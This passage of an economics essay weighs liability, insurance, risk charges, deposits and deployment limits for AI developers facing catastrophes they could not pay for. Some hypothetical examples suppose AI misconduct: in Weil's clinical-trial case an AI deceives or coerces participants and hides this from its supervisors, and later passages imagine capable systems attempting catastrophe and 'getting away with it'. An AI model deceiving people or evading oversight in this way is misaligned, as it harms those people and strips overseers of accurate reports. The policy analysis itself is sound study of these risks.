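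In a later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout gives more weight to failures. Insurers have sometimes underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information. He suggests a single specialist insurer for AI catastrophes, ideally owned by the developers, because it would not have to compete on price. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

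### Which lessons apply to AI?

The number of operators affects the size of a fund and what a regulator can learn. The FDIC collects from more than 4,000 banks and the nuclear scheme has 95 reactors, but only a few companies develop the most capable AI systems. If five of them each paid $500m a year, raising $100bn would take forty years. A government would therefore have to lend to the fund, cover part of the loss itself or, as in nuclear power, make the surviving companies pay more after a disaster.

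Banks also have a much longer loss record than nuclear power. The FDIC has seen hundreds of failures and can compare failed banks with similar ones that survived. Nuclear insurers have so few losses that they set premiums mainly by judgement, as Hanson's draft acknowledges. AI is closer to nuclear power in this respect, so a regulator that adopted a detailed schedule like the FDIC's could make its discounts seem far better supported by evidence than they were.

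Nuclear technology changes slowly. A reactor's size and location stay the same for decades, and inspectors can compare its operating record from year to year. An AI developer can replace a model within months and give it new tools in a day, so a good record for one model may reveal little about the next. Charges for AI would therefore have to depend on recent tests and current conditions of use, which cost more to check than a reactor's capacity.

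Even in nuclear power, the rules can fit new designs poorly. Reactors with less than 100 megawatts of electrical capacity don't have to join the second layer. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six 77-megawatt NuScale reactors. A single policy of up to $74m could cover all six, although together they would produce 462 megawatts. Doane warns that several small reactors could have much lower requirements than one large reactor with similar output. An AI charge that began at a certain model size would have the same weakness if a developer could combine many smaller models into one service.

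Losses that affect all operators at once are dangerous for any shared fund. Protos' *US banks face $486 billion in unrealized losses* reports that higher interest rates had reduced the value of banks' securities by that amount in the third quarter of 2026, about three times the size of the deposit insurance fund. The banks don't lose this money if they can hold the securities until they are repaid. But Silicon Valley Bank failed after a run in which it had to sell securities at a loss, and similar runs on many banks could cost the fund a great deal.

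AI systems could fail together because several developers use the same software, or because one method of attack works on all their models. A disaster at one company could also reduce the others' ability to pay. After Fukushima, Japan eventually shut down all its reactors, including the undamaged ones. If a government suspended every similar AI system after a disaster, the developers would lose their revenue just when the fund needed their money.

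## Can damages be changed to reach harms no developer could pay for?

A developer with $10bn loses no more in a $5tn disaster than in a $10bn one, so ordinary damages give it no reason to prevent the additional harm. Supporters of liability have proposed making the developer pay more for smaller accidents, while it can still pay, or bringing in money from rivals, insurers or investors. These proposals usually require someone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which a court awarding ordinary damages never has to do.

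| Change to liability | Who estimates the chance of catastrophe? | Who pays for a loss beyond the developer's assets? |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages after a smaller accident | A jury, with the help of experts | Nobody, so victims bear it |
| Damages above the harm for ordinary accidents | Lawmakers, when they choose the multiple | Nobody, so victims bear it |
| Liability that all frontier developers share | Rivals, when they decide whom to watch | The rivals, until they run out of money too |
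| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, for losses up to the policy limit | The insurer up to that limit, then victims |
| Capital posted before deployment | The regulator, when it sets the deposit or the safety standard | The deposit, if the developer hasn't taken it back |

### Punitive damages after a near miss

US courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss, and add punitive damages when the defendant behaved especially badly. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes using punitive damages to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen. They would apply when an AI system causes an accident that its developer can pay for, but fails in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

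In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10m in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2bn, which is divided among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20m on top of the $100,000.

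The jury calculates the $2bn the way a regulator would calculate an expected-harm charge, by multiplying the probability of a harm that hasn't happened by its size. But the jury does this only after an accident, and the money goes to the people hurt in that accident, not to the victims of a later catastrophe.

The $2bn is enough only if an accident like this was certain to happen. If it had a 10% chance of happening, the developer would have expected to pay $200m for imposing a $2bn risk. Weil gives a fuller formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's punitive damages are

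S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for the developer to pay for. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is all the smaller, payable harm that the developer should have expected to cause. With a 10% chance of the $10m accident, C_T is $1m. The plaintiffs together then receive ten times N, or $20bn, and the developer pays $2bn on average. (Weil also describes C_T as the harm the system has actually done, which would bring the award back down to $2bn.)

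The last fraction assigns more of the punitive damages to accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. E_P is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this value across all the accidents the system might cause. A developer would therefore probably pay much more if its system deceived people than if it made a mistake in arithmetic.

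In the $300m example, suppose the careless deployment has a 10% chance of a near miss each year, ten times its chance of a disaster, and that care halves both chances. If the developer had to pay $10bn after each near miss, it would pay an average of $1bn a year without care and $500m with it. The programme would then be worth its cost even to a developer with only $10bn. Under ordinary damages for the disaster alone, that developer would save only $50m a year by taking care.

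The rarer near misses are, the larger each award has to be. At a 2% chance of a near miss, the award should be $50bn, but the developer could pay only $10bn. Taking care would save it $100m a year in punitive damages, which is too little to justify the programme. Near misses have to be at least six times as common as disasters for the programme to be worthwhile to this developer.

### What a jury learns from an accident

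Weil argues that a jury can estimate the risk better than a regulator, because by the time of the trial a particular system has failed in a particular way. But he says the jury should not raise its estimate merely because the accident happened. N is what a reasonable person would have estimated at deployment, given what the developer knew or should have known. He was a little less strict in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, where he told Filan that juries could revise their estimates somewhat but should be careful not to overdo it.

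This caution is needed because a near miss raises the estimate of expected harm. The estimator in the earlier example thinks annual risks of 1% and 0.1% are equally likely, and expects ten near misses for every $100bn disaster. Before any accident, expected harm is $550m a year and the chance of a near miss is 5.5%, so the right award is $10bn ($550m divided by 5.5%). After a near miss, expected harm rises to about $920m a year. If a jury divided this new figure by the old 5.5% chance, it would award nearly $17bn, and developers would pay about two thirds too much on average.

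The restriction makes the jury's advantage smaller than it appears. Jurors can study a real failure and ask what the developer should have noticed, but they still have to estimate the chance of something far worse. Weil suggests that experts list possible routes to catastrophe, then test whether the system could carry out each one and, if so, how likely it would be to do it. The total would be a minimum estimate of the risk, because the experts would miss some routes. A regulator could run many of the same tests before deployment.

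### Legal obstacles and erratic awards

Existing US law would block most of these awards. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and victims of AI accidents could rarely prove either. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation, and in the clinical trial they are 200 times compensation.

Weil told Filan that he doesn't expect courts to change these rules on their own. Polinsky and Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the injurers who escape suit, and courts didn't adopt that idea either. Weil would rather legislatures act, and he thinks a statute might answer part of the due process objection because it would warn companies in advance.

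Filan also asked whether juries might award almost random amounts, or just punish the bigger party. Weil replied that awards can vary as long as they are about right on average, because developers respond to the payment they expect. But this works only for a developer that can pay the largest awards. Suppose the right award for a near miss is $10bn, but juries award $1bn half the time and $19bn the other half. A developer with only $10bn would pay $5.5bn on average. If the chance of a near miss were 10% each year, care would save the developer $275m a year, slightly less than the programme costs.

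A fixed formula would make awards more predictable. Filan mentioned one by the economist Robin Hanson, in which punitive damages rise with the number of listed warning signs that apply to the accident. Weil found the formula fairly arbitrary and doubted that juries could say yes or no to every sign. He would still welcome a good formula in a statute, but thinks nobody has one yet.

Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. Suppose that for $50m a year a developer could reduce the chance of a near miss from 10% to 2% while the chance of disaster stayed at 1%. Weil's formula would raise the award from $10bn to $50bn, so a developer that could pay in full would save nothing on punitive damages. But a developer with $10bn could pay no more than that, so its expected payment would fall from $1bn to $200m a year. After paying the $50m, it would gain $750m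 a year, compared with $200m from the real safety programme. Weil recognizes this danger but sees no strong reason to think it likely.

Punitive damages can't work if a catastrophe comes without warning. Filan worried about AI systems that are capable enough to do terrible things and get away with them. Weil expects some of these systems to try too early and fail, or to care so little about the future that they don't mind being caught. He accepts that governments would need other policies if near misses turned out to be unlikely. If the catastrophe came first, victims could collect only what the developer had left, as they can now.

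### Weil's case against a risk tax

Weil once campaigned for a carbon tax, but he thinks AI differs from carbon in two ways. Every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same harm, whereas two AI systems of the same size can pose very different risks. Victims of AI will also more often be able to identify the system that hurt them, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. A tax on size would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one. Weil instead wants liability to act as a "misalignment tax" on systems that don't do what their developers intended.

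This is a strong argument against a flat charge, for much the same reason that Shavell found that a single rate works badly when dangers vary. It is weaker against a charge based on tests of each system. Weil answers that regulators can't assess the risk well enough before deployment, and that if they could, they might as well decide directly whether to allow the system. But he also wants to require developers to buy insurance, and an insurer has to assess the risk before deployment too.

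Weil has a better argument about precautions that nobody has invented yet. No one knows how to make extremely capable AI systems reliably safe, so a regulator can't write a complete list of what developers should do. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for new methods. Under ordinary damages, a method that works saves the developer money because fewer accidents happen, whereas an expected-harm charge falls only if the regulator recognizes that the method works. Weil's punitive damages are closer to the charge here, because a jury has to recognize that the new method reduced N.

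Weil points out that any policy to reduce AI risk relies on some estimate of the risk. But a court can award ordinary damages without making one. Weil would have juries estimate N, which gives up part of this advantage to reach harms that ordinary damages can't.

Weil also concedes that liability can't reach every harm. Suppose one company publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and a third company then rushes out a system that causes an accident. No court would hold the first company responsible. Weil doesn't expect liability to deal with political disinformation either. A charge could cover such harms in principle, though the regulator would find them very hard to estimate.

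### Higher damages for ordinary accidents

Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study liability for partly autonomous products, such as self-driving cars. Both the AI and its human user can cause ordinary accidents that hurt other people. The AI may also cause harm so large that nobody can realistically make the company pay for it in full. In the model, companies can give their products too much autonomy, and making them pay more than the actual harm after an ordinary accident can reduce this problem. Chen and Hua find that society can gain from these higher damages even if companies then do less research.

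In a hypothetical example, each hour of autonomous driving causes $1 of expected ordinary harm and $1 of expected extreme harm, and the company never pays for the extreme harm. If courts double the damages for ordinary accidents, the company expects to pay $2 per hour, which equals the total expected harm. The company then lets the AI drive only when an hour of autonomy is worth at least $2.

Doubling the damages also gives the company the right reward for research that makes the AI safer in general. If a project cuts both kinds of harm by a tenth, the company and society each save 20 cents an hour, but if it halves only the extreme harm, society saves 50 cents and the company saves nothing. A project that halves only the ordinary harm saves society 50 cents and the company a dollar, so the company would spend too much on it.

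Chen and Hua find that a well-designed liability rule can produce the right level of autonomy and balanced research into the AI's general risk. But no liability rule is fully efficient if companies can aim research at the extreme risk. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, they add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better.

Lawmakers would also have to know something about the extreme harm to choose the multiple. Doubling is right in the example only because the two kinds of harm are equal. If the extreme harm were $10 an hour, damages would have to be eleven times the ordinary harm. Weil's formula could reward research into extreme risk, since that research reduces N, but only if a jury could tell that the research had worked.

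### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes keeping the rules on who is liable but making other firms share the losses. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe it couldn't fully pay for, all the other frontier developers would have to cover the remainder. Friedman takes the idea from US state associations that step in when an insurer fails. Riskier developers would pay larger shares, under a formula that might use computing power, model size and revenue from AI.

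If the developer with $10bn caused a $100bn disaster, four rivals might owe $22.5bn each. The developer still wouldn't want to spend $300m on the programme, because care would still save it only $50m a year. But its carelessness would cost each rival $225m a year on average, and care would halve that. Together the four rivals would save $450m a year, so they could pay for the programme and still save money. No rival would pay for it alone, because it would save only $112.5m a year.

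The scheme therefore depends on cooperation between competitors. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and audits, share tools for controlling AI systems, or insure one another through a mutual company, as many of the largest US law firms do. He suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law to allow this. Competitors may understand an AI system better than a regulator does. But they might use safety agreements to hold back a smaller company, and they would have to see one another's test results, which companies normally keep secret.

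The formula would do little to reward developers for being careful, because all three suggested measures mainly reflect a company's size. It also covers only what a developer pays for other companies' disasters.

Friedman considers whether developers would take more risks if they expected rivals to share the cost. His simplest safeguard is to make the responsible developer spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything, so that it loses as much as it would now. But bankruptcy could interrupt important safety work or let a less careful company acquire the developer's staff and technology. So he also considers making the rivals pay before the developer has spent everything, perhaps as a loan that the developer has to repay.

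No official has to estimate the chance of a disaster, because rivals pay only after one happens. But the rivals need an estimate to know how much another company's precautions are worth to them, and they may be just as optimistic as that company. The shared money could also run out, since even all the frontier developers together would struggle to pay for a disaster as costly as Covid-19.

### Compulsory insurance

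Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a system only if an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the developer could afford, or if investors provided enough capital for the developer to self-insure. The premium would then be a charge for expected harm, set by a private company.

Insurance also deals with developers that don't believe in the risk. Weil accepts that liability alone would have little effect on a company whose leaders dismiss AI catastrophes. The insurer would base the premium on its own estimate of the risk, and it has reason to be cautious because it would have to pay the claim.

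No AI policy now on sale comes close to covering the $100bn disaster in the example, and Weil told Filan that insurance policies in general seem to stop at around $10bn. He would start with a low estimate of what companies can insure and raise it for any developer that bought more cover. If a developer bought a $100bn policy, only the risk of larger catastrophes would count towards punitive damages.

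In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Trout compares a bad insurance requirement with a better one. The bad one would make many companies buy about $100m of cover for a wide range of AI harms and let insurers exclude catastrophes. Insurers competing for customers would mostly wait to learn about the risk from claims. The largest developers would use pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, so no outsider would examine what the developers were doing.

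Trout's better requirement would apply only to a few frontier developers and a few named types of catastrophe. Each developer would need at least about $2bn of cover, including for failures of critical infrastructure and for biological and nuclear harms. The insurer would have to be financially strong and could not be the developer's own captive. Trout expects the market to fail somewhere above $500m of cover, so he would have the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If the developers didn't form one, the government would threaten to make insurance companies cover them jointly.

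Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few hundred million dollars of cover to cost about 6% to 10% of the policy limit. At that rate, $2bn of cover would cost $120m to $200m. In the example of the $300m programme, that premium is six to ten times the insurer's expected payout for a careless developer, but at most a fifth of the $1bn of expected harm. Even if the insurer halved the premium for a careful developer, the developer would save at most $100m, a third of the programme's cost.

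The premium alone would therefore not make this developer careful. An insurer can also refuse cover unless the developer takes a particular precaution, as cyber insurers do when they require multi-factor authentication. Trout accepts that insurers may only be able to base premiums on crude features of a company, such as its size and the sector that uses its products. Such premiums would affect how much a developer deploys more than how carefully it deploys.

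He would combine the requirement with strict liability. Under negligence, courts tend to compare a company's precautions with normal practice in its industry. A single insurer that covered every developer could then limit claims by keeping undemanding precautions normal, and would have less reason to pay for research that might raise the standard.

Trout reviews how insurers have priced other catastrophes and concludes that they price the dangers they foresee, such as nuclear accidents, fairly well. They did badly with terrorism before 2001 and with business losses from pandemic lockdowns, which they hadn't foreseen. He suggests requiring the AI insurer to search systematically for new threats. But the insurer has a financial reason to study possible losses only up to the policy limit, because a $5tn disaster would cost it no more than a $2bn one.

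Trout and Weil disagree about who should bear the losses above that limit. Trout would accept a high cap on developers' liability, but Weil wants developers to bear all of those losses, directly or through insurance. Weil argues that the nuclear model of capped liability suits AI poorly because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, whereas no regulator could write rules to make every powerful AI system safe.

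### Capital posted before deployment

If a developer hands over money before deployment, that money is still available if the developer later goes bankrupt. In the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan proposes that developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the intellectual work that people do) put capital into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before they deploy.

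Tan models a race between two sides, which could be companies or countries. V is the value of the technology, I is the cost of investing in it, and π is the probability that the system is safe. If it isn't safe, each side loses D, whichever of them deployed it. When the winner takes the whole prize, the expected results are:

Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Waiting while the other side deploys: −(1 − π)D

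Each side bears the same expected cost of catastrophe whether it deploys first or waits, so that cost doesn't affect its choice. Each side prefers to deploy first whenever V is more than I/π, however large D is. Suppose V is $1tn, I is $90bn, π is 90% and D is $9tn. The side that deploys first loses $90bn on average, while the side that waits loses $900bn. Both therefore race, although deployment makes them $990bn worse off in total.

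The result depends on the assumption that waiting doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival deploys an equally risky system anyway. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the two sides choose whether to start racing. In that model, the two sides can cooperate if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of winning.

A deposit restores some deterrence because only the side that deploys can lose it, which in Tan's formulas happens if its system proves unsafe. With a deposit of 2D, a side deploys only when the two sides gain overall, but here that deposit would be $18tn, and Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. Smaller deposits would still discourage some dangerous deployments, and 2D could be a useful target for survivable disasters. Even then, a side might sacrifice its deposit if losing the race meant losing everything.

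A threat to take the money after human extinction would deter nobody. Tan therefore says that a developer should forfeit its deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. The formulas, however, assume that it loses the deposit only with probability 1 − π. If an uncertified developer were sure to lose it, a deposit of 2(1 − π)D, or $1.8tn, would be enough. That is the expected harm to both sides, so forfeiting it would amount to an expected-harm charge on uncertified systems. A certified developer would get its money back and pay nothing for the remaining risk, much like a careful developer under negligence.

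The choice of trigger matters just as much in the $300m example. If the developer forfeited its deposit only after a disaster, it would have to post $100bn to face the full harm. Beyond their expected loss, investors would want compensation for tying up that much money. Even one percentage point a year would cost the developer $1bn annually, so it would give up a deployment that was worth having.

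A deposit of more than $300m would be enough to deter the developer from skipping the safety programme, provided that skipping it meant losing the deposit and inspectors were certain to notice. The regulator could set that deposit without estimating the risk of very large losses, but it would need an estimate to decide whether the programme was worth requiring. After a $100bn disaster, a deposit of that size would cover less than 1% of victims' losses, and the developer might already have got it back after being certified.

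## When do combinations or limits on deployment do better than either alone?

A state can use damages and a tax together. According to Shavell's 2010 comparison, the best combination is for courts to award damages in full and for the tax to cover only the expected harm that damages miss because some victims never sue.

### Full damages and a smaller charge

As before, p is the chance that victims sue, and y(e) is the expected harm from each unit of activity when the injurer spends e on care. If e_J is the care that an injurer takes under damages alone, the best tax on each unit is (Proposition 8)

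t = (1 − p)y(e_J).

Damages and the tax add up to y(e_J), the whole expected harm at that level of care, so the injurer chooses the right amount of activity for that level. The state shouldn't reduce damages and raise the tax instead, because a flat tax, unlike damages, gives the injurer no reason to take precautions that officials don't see.

Suppose a solvent developer is considering a deployment with the same risks as the one in the $300m example, but which would bring in only $750m a year. Victims sue 80% of the time. Taking care saves the developer $400m in damages, so it does, and it expects to pay $400m in damages and keep $50m. But the expected harm is $500m, which is $100m more than the developer pays, so society loses an expected $50m. A flat charge of $100m, a fifth of the expected harm, would stop this deployment. The original $900m deployment would still be profitable after paying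 the same charge.

Shavell reaches a similar result when some injurers are more dangerous than others and the regulator can't tell them apart (Proposition 4). Injurers should again be liable for full damages. The tax should be above zero and, under a technical condition on the injurers' benefits, below the average expected harm.

For instance, suppose half of developers cause $0.5bn of expected harm per unit of deployment, the other half cause $1.5bn, and victims sue half the time. If the value of each additional unit falls linearly, the best charge to add to damages is $0.5bn per unit. The safer developers then expect to pay $0.75bn per unit in charges and damages, and the others $1.25bn. These payments still differ from the harm caused, but the resulting loss to society is a quarter of the loss under the best flat charge alone and a fifth of the loss under damages alone.

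Shavell leaves out higher damages to make up for missing lawsuits, noting that an injurer might not have enough assets to pay them.

### A charge for what the developer can't pay

Shavell's formula doesn't cover limited assets, but a similar one is easy to derive. Let H be the harm, which varies, and A the developer's payable limit. If victims always sue, the developer pays E[min(H, A)] on average in damages. The charge should therefore be

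E[H] − E[min(H, A)],

which is the expected harm above the limit. If victims sue only with probability p, the charge becomes E[H] − pE[min(H, A)].

In the $300m example, a careless developer with a $10bn limit expects to pay $100m a year in damages, so the charge is $900m. If the charge is the same whether or not the developer takes care, care still saves it only $50m in damages, and it won't spend $300m on the programme. It gives up the deployment in the example, but it would go ahead carelessly with a deployment that earned $2bn. If the charge falls to $450m for a careful developer, care saves $500m in total, and the developer deploys with care.

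This arrangement also removes the benefit of using a small company to limit damages. If the developer moved the deployment into a subsidiary with $1bn, expected damages would fall from $100m to $10m, but the charge would rise from $900m to $990m. However, the regulator has to know how much each company can pay. It could require proof every year, as the US nuclear scheme does.

However, the arrangement doesn't correct developers' optimism about risk. A developer that could pay the full $100bn would owe no charge, so it would skip the programme if it put the risk at 0.1% instead of 1%. An equally optimistic developer with $10bn would adopt the programme to save $450m on the charge. The state could instead set one boundary for everyone, such as $10bn, then charge for all expected harm above it and excuse developers from damages for that part. The optimistic $100bn developer would then adopt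 the programme too. But rich developers would lose their incentive to take precautions that the regulator can't verify against large disasters.

With a heavy tail, the charge covers the part of expected harm that is hardest to estimate. In the earlier distribution, every incident does at least $10m of harm. If the tail index α is 1.1 instead of 1.5, a developer with a $10bn limit pays roughly twice as much in damages per incident, an average of $60m instead of $29m. The average harm above the limit rises about eightyfold, from $0.6m to $50m.

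Even so, the combination makes some mistakes less serious. In the earlier example of a deployment that earns $900m and causes ten incidents a year, a charge based on a mistaken α of 1.1 stopped a useful deployment. If the developer also had to pay damages, the regulator would charge only $500m for the harm above $10bn. The developer would pay another $294m in actual damages and could still afford to deploy. But if the regulator made the opposite mistake, the developer would pay about $605m a year and deploy when it shouldn't.

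### How to avoid charging twice

If a careful developer remained fully liable on top of its $500m annual charge, it would pay almost double even if it got its past charges back after a disaster. After ten years it would have paid $5bn, and a 0.5% annual chance of getting that back is worth only $25m a year.

The state therefore has to decide in advance which part of the harm damages will cover and which part the charge will cover. Insured losses belong in the part covered by damages, because the developer has already paid a premium for them. If a developer with $10bn in assets buys $2bn of insurance, the charge should apply only to harm above $12bn.

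### Compensation for victims

The state can decide on compensation separately, because how it spends the charge doesn't affect developers' incentives. It has to decide in advance if victims are to rely on compensation.

Suppose the $100bn disaster happens after a careful developer with a $10bn limit has paid its $450m annual charge for twenty years. Victims can collect $10bn from the developer. The charges have raised $9bn, or somewhat more with interest, so about $81bn of the loss remains uncovered. The state would have to borrow most of that or raise it from taxpayers.

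The state could pay victims quickly and then take over their claims against the developer. It would have to enforce those claims, because letting the developer keep its $10bn would remove the part of the developer's incentive to avoid harm that comes from damages.

Full compensation can also make potential victims less careful. A bank that expects the state to cover every loss from an AI-driven cyberattack has less reason to keep backup systems. To preserve that incentive, the state might pay for injuries in full but for only part of business losses. It would also have to decide whether to compensate people abroad. If it charged developers for expected harm to people abroad but paid only its own citizens, it would profit from the risk to people in other countries.

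### Charges compared with limits

A regulator could also limit deployment directly. The usual starting point for comparing limits with charges is Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), which examines whether an authority should set a price and let producers choose the quantity, or set the quantity itself. An authority that knew the producers' costs and the public's benefits would get the same result either way. Weitzman supposes that the authority is unsure of both and has to set a single price or quantity before finding out.

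His example is clean air. Let C″ be how fast the cost of another unit of clean air rises, and let B″, a negative number, be how fast its benefit falls. Let σ² be the variance of the authority's error about the cost of another unit. The expected advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

In the case of AI, clean air corresponds to holding back deployment. Its cost is the value that developers give up, and its benefit is the harm avoided. Let v be how fast the value of another unit of deployment falls, and d how fast the expected harm from another unit rises. The formula becomes

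Δ = σ²(v − d)/(2v²).

A charge is better if v is larger than d, and a limit is better if d is larger.

Suppose each unit of deployment is worth $10m less to developers than the one before, and the regulator's estimate of that value is equally likely to be $100m too high or too low. With a single-rate charge, developers deploy ten units more or fewer than the regulator planned. If every unit does the same expected harm, this is good, because they deploy more when deployment is worth more. If harm rises steeply, ten additional units could be very costly. Compared with the best fixed limit, the results are:

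| Increase in expected harm from one unit to the next | Single-rate charge | Charge that rises with deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500m better | $500m better |
| $10m | Equal | $250m better |
| $30m | $1bn worse | $125m better |

A charge that rises in line with expected harm is never worse than the limit here, which is the point Kaplow and Shavell made about fixed tax rates. Weitzman accepts that an authority could announce a whole schedule, but considers only single prices and quantities because they are simple and common. A schedule is harder to use with several developers because the right rate for each depends on how much the others deploy.

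Uncertainty about harm doesn't appear in the formula. If each unit does $50m more harm than the regulator expected, the charge was too low and the limit was too loose. Neither a fixed charge nor a fixed limit changes when harm is higher than expected, so on average the error costs society the same under both. The comparison depends on how developers respond and how costly that response could be.

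This changes if harm tends to rise with value. A more capable system is probably both more useful and more dangerous, so under a charge, developers would deploy more just when each unit did more harm. In the example with no rise in harm, the charge loses its entire $500m advantage if every unexpected dollar of value comes with 50 cents of unexpected harm. The regulator can avoid some of this loss by charging more for capabilities it can observe.

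When there are several developers, a charge also leads those with the most valuable uses to deploy more and the others less, which separate fixed limits can't do. In the row where harm rises by $30m, the charge would do $200m better than separate limits if there were five equal developers whose values varied independently, but the limits would do $1bn better if those values all rose and fell together. The leading AI developers use similar methods and hardware, so the second figure is probably closer to their situation. Tradable permits would fix the total amount of deployment while still letting developers with more valuable uses deploy more.

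AI harm could also cross borders, and countries may regulate it separately. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) extends the comparison to jurisdictions that pollute one another and act strategically. If their uncertainties are independent, each should still choose between a price and a quantity by comparing the slopes of its own marginal benefits and marginal costs.

### Do heavy tails call for limits?

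Under Weitzman's formula, the possibility of extreme harm favors limits over charges only if each additional unit of deployment adds more expected harm than the one before. A heavy tail doesn't establish this, because it describes only how large a single disaster could be. If every copy of a system has the same independent chance of causing a $5tn disaster, each copy adds about the same expected harm, and a single-rate charge is better than a limit, however heavy the tail is.

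Each additional deployment can add less expected harm than the one before. Suppose each of a hundred deployments has an independent 1% chance of helping someone start an epidemic that can happen only once. The first deployment adds one percentage point to the risk, but the hundredth adds only 0.37 percentage points, because by then the epidemic would probably have happened anyway. A limit of fifty deployments would prevent less than half of the risk, so it may be best to allow either none of the deployments or nearly all of them.

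The argument for a limit is much stronger when many copies could fail together. Under the earlier assumption about risk aversion (η = 2), losing 80% of everyone's consumption is six times as bad as losing 40%. If a common fault would do damage in proportion to the number of copies, doubling their number could make a failure six times as bad. A limit would also make sense if defenders could handle a few attacks at once but not a thousand.

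A small error in a charge could also have a large effect on how widely software is deployed, because developers can make more copies cheaply. If the value of another copy hardly falls as deployment grows, v is close to zero, and a slightly low charge could lead to far more deployment than the regulator intended. Weitzman thinks planners may often prefer quantities because a badly chosen price can go disastrously wrong in more situations.

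But the regulator still has to estimate the tail to choose a limit. Weitzman points out that an authority needs the same information to find the right quantity as to find the right price. A regulator that can't tell whether α is 1.1 or 1.5 doesn't know whether to allow ten deployments or a thousand.

### A limit that changes with the evidence

The strongest theoretical argument for limits is about what developers learn in private. The November 2025 version of *Robust Technology Regulation* studies a technology that is either safe or dangerous and that nobody can withdraw once a company has developed or deployed it. The company is less cautious than the regulator and learns at least as much about the danger. Because the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly how cautious it is, the regulator looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

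In the newer version, the best rule is to charge nothing for additional development or deployment up to a limit and forbid everything beyond it. As in the 2024 version, the limit changes with the regulator's own information, but there is no fixed tax, because tax revenue no longer counts as a benefit.

To see what can go wrong without a limit, suppose a developer can give a system a small release and then a full one. Each stage is worth $1bn if the system is safe. If it is dangerous, the small release does $2bn of harm and the full release does another $18bn, of which the developer bears a tenth. At first, everyone thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous. On average, society would then gain $400m from the small release but lose $2.8bn from continuing to the full one.

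A charge of $500m for each stage would lead the developer to stop after the small release. But if no accident happens and its estimate of the danger falls to 15%, the developer expects to make $80m from full release. Society would still lose $1.85bn on average, and should want full release only if the chance of danger is below about 5%. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism". A hard limit at the small release prevents full release in this case, and so does a charge that rises steeply enough.

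No charge applies below the limit because an incautious company stops only when the news is very bad, and by then society wants it to stop too. A charge could stop a more responsible company too early. In the example, a developer that bore all of the harm and saw a 30% chance of danger would be right to go ahead with the small release, worth $100m. A charge of $360m, the regulator's estimate of the expected harm to outsiders, would stop it.

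But that charge would also stop a developer that bore a tenth of the harm, saw a 60% chance of danger and would otherwise cost society $800m by deploying. Having no charge does best in the model because rules are ranked by their worst case, in which the developer might already be responsible. A regulator that knows developers bear little of the harm could reasonably combine a limit on deployment with a charge on deployment below that limit. The model also leaves out the care developers take, which free deployment up to a limit does nothing to encourage.

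Koh and Sanguanmoo point out a further weakness of liability: a regulator can penalize a company for developing a dangerous technology only after learning that it is dangerous, and by then the harm may have happened. In an appendix to the 2024 version of their paper, limited payments after harm reduce this problem but don't remove it, so damages and a limit on deployment can work together.

Drug trials already use changing limits. A company tests a new drug on progressively larger groups, and regulators can stop the trials if early results are bad. Financial sandboxes have a more mixed record. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a legal review that found some regulators became "cheerleaders" for the companies they had admitted, and that harmful products such as predatory loans spread as a result. They regard this as a hidden subsidy that makes a company less willing to stop when it learns something worrying.

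A regulator may also learn by waiting, for example as researchers study a system that is already in use. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) add this kind of learning to the model and find that the best rule becomes a cap on how much a company can scale up in each period. The result still holds if researchers can also make the technology safer over time. The paper does not specify where the cap should be or who should enforce it.

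### When harm is irreversible

Irreversible harm is a good reason to wait for information, but it doesn't always require a ban. Suppose publishing a model's weights would be worth $3bn, the expected harm is equally likely to be zero or $4bn, and a year of research would show which. Publishing now is worth $1bn on average. If a year's delay reduces the $3bn by a tenth, waiting is worth $1.35bn on average, because the weights would be published only if the research showed the expected harm to be zero.

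An expected-harm charge can produce the same decision. If the developer published now, it would pay a $2bn charge and make a $1bn profit. If it waited, the regulator would revise the charge to zero or $4bn, and the developer would expect a profit of $1.35bn. It would therefore wait, as long as it trusted the regulator to revise the charge.

If a rival were about to publish a similar model, however, the developer might expect to earn nothing by waiting and so publish at once. To prevent this, the regulator would have to ban both companies from publishing for a year or charge each more than $3bn, which would have the same effect.

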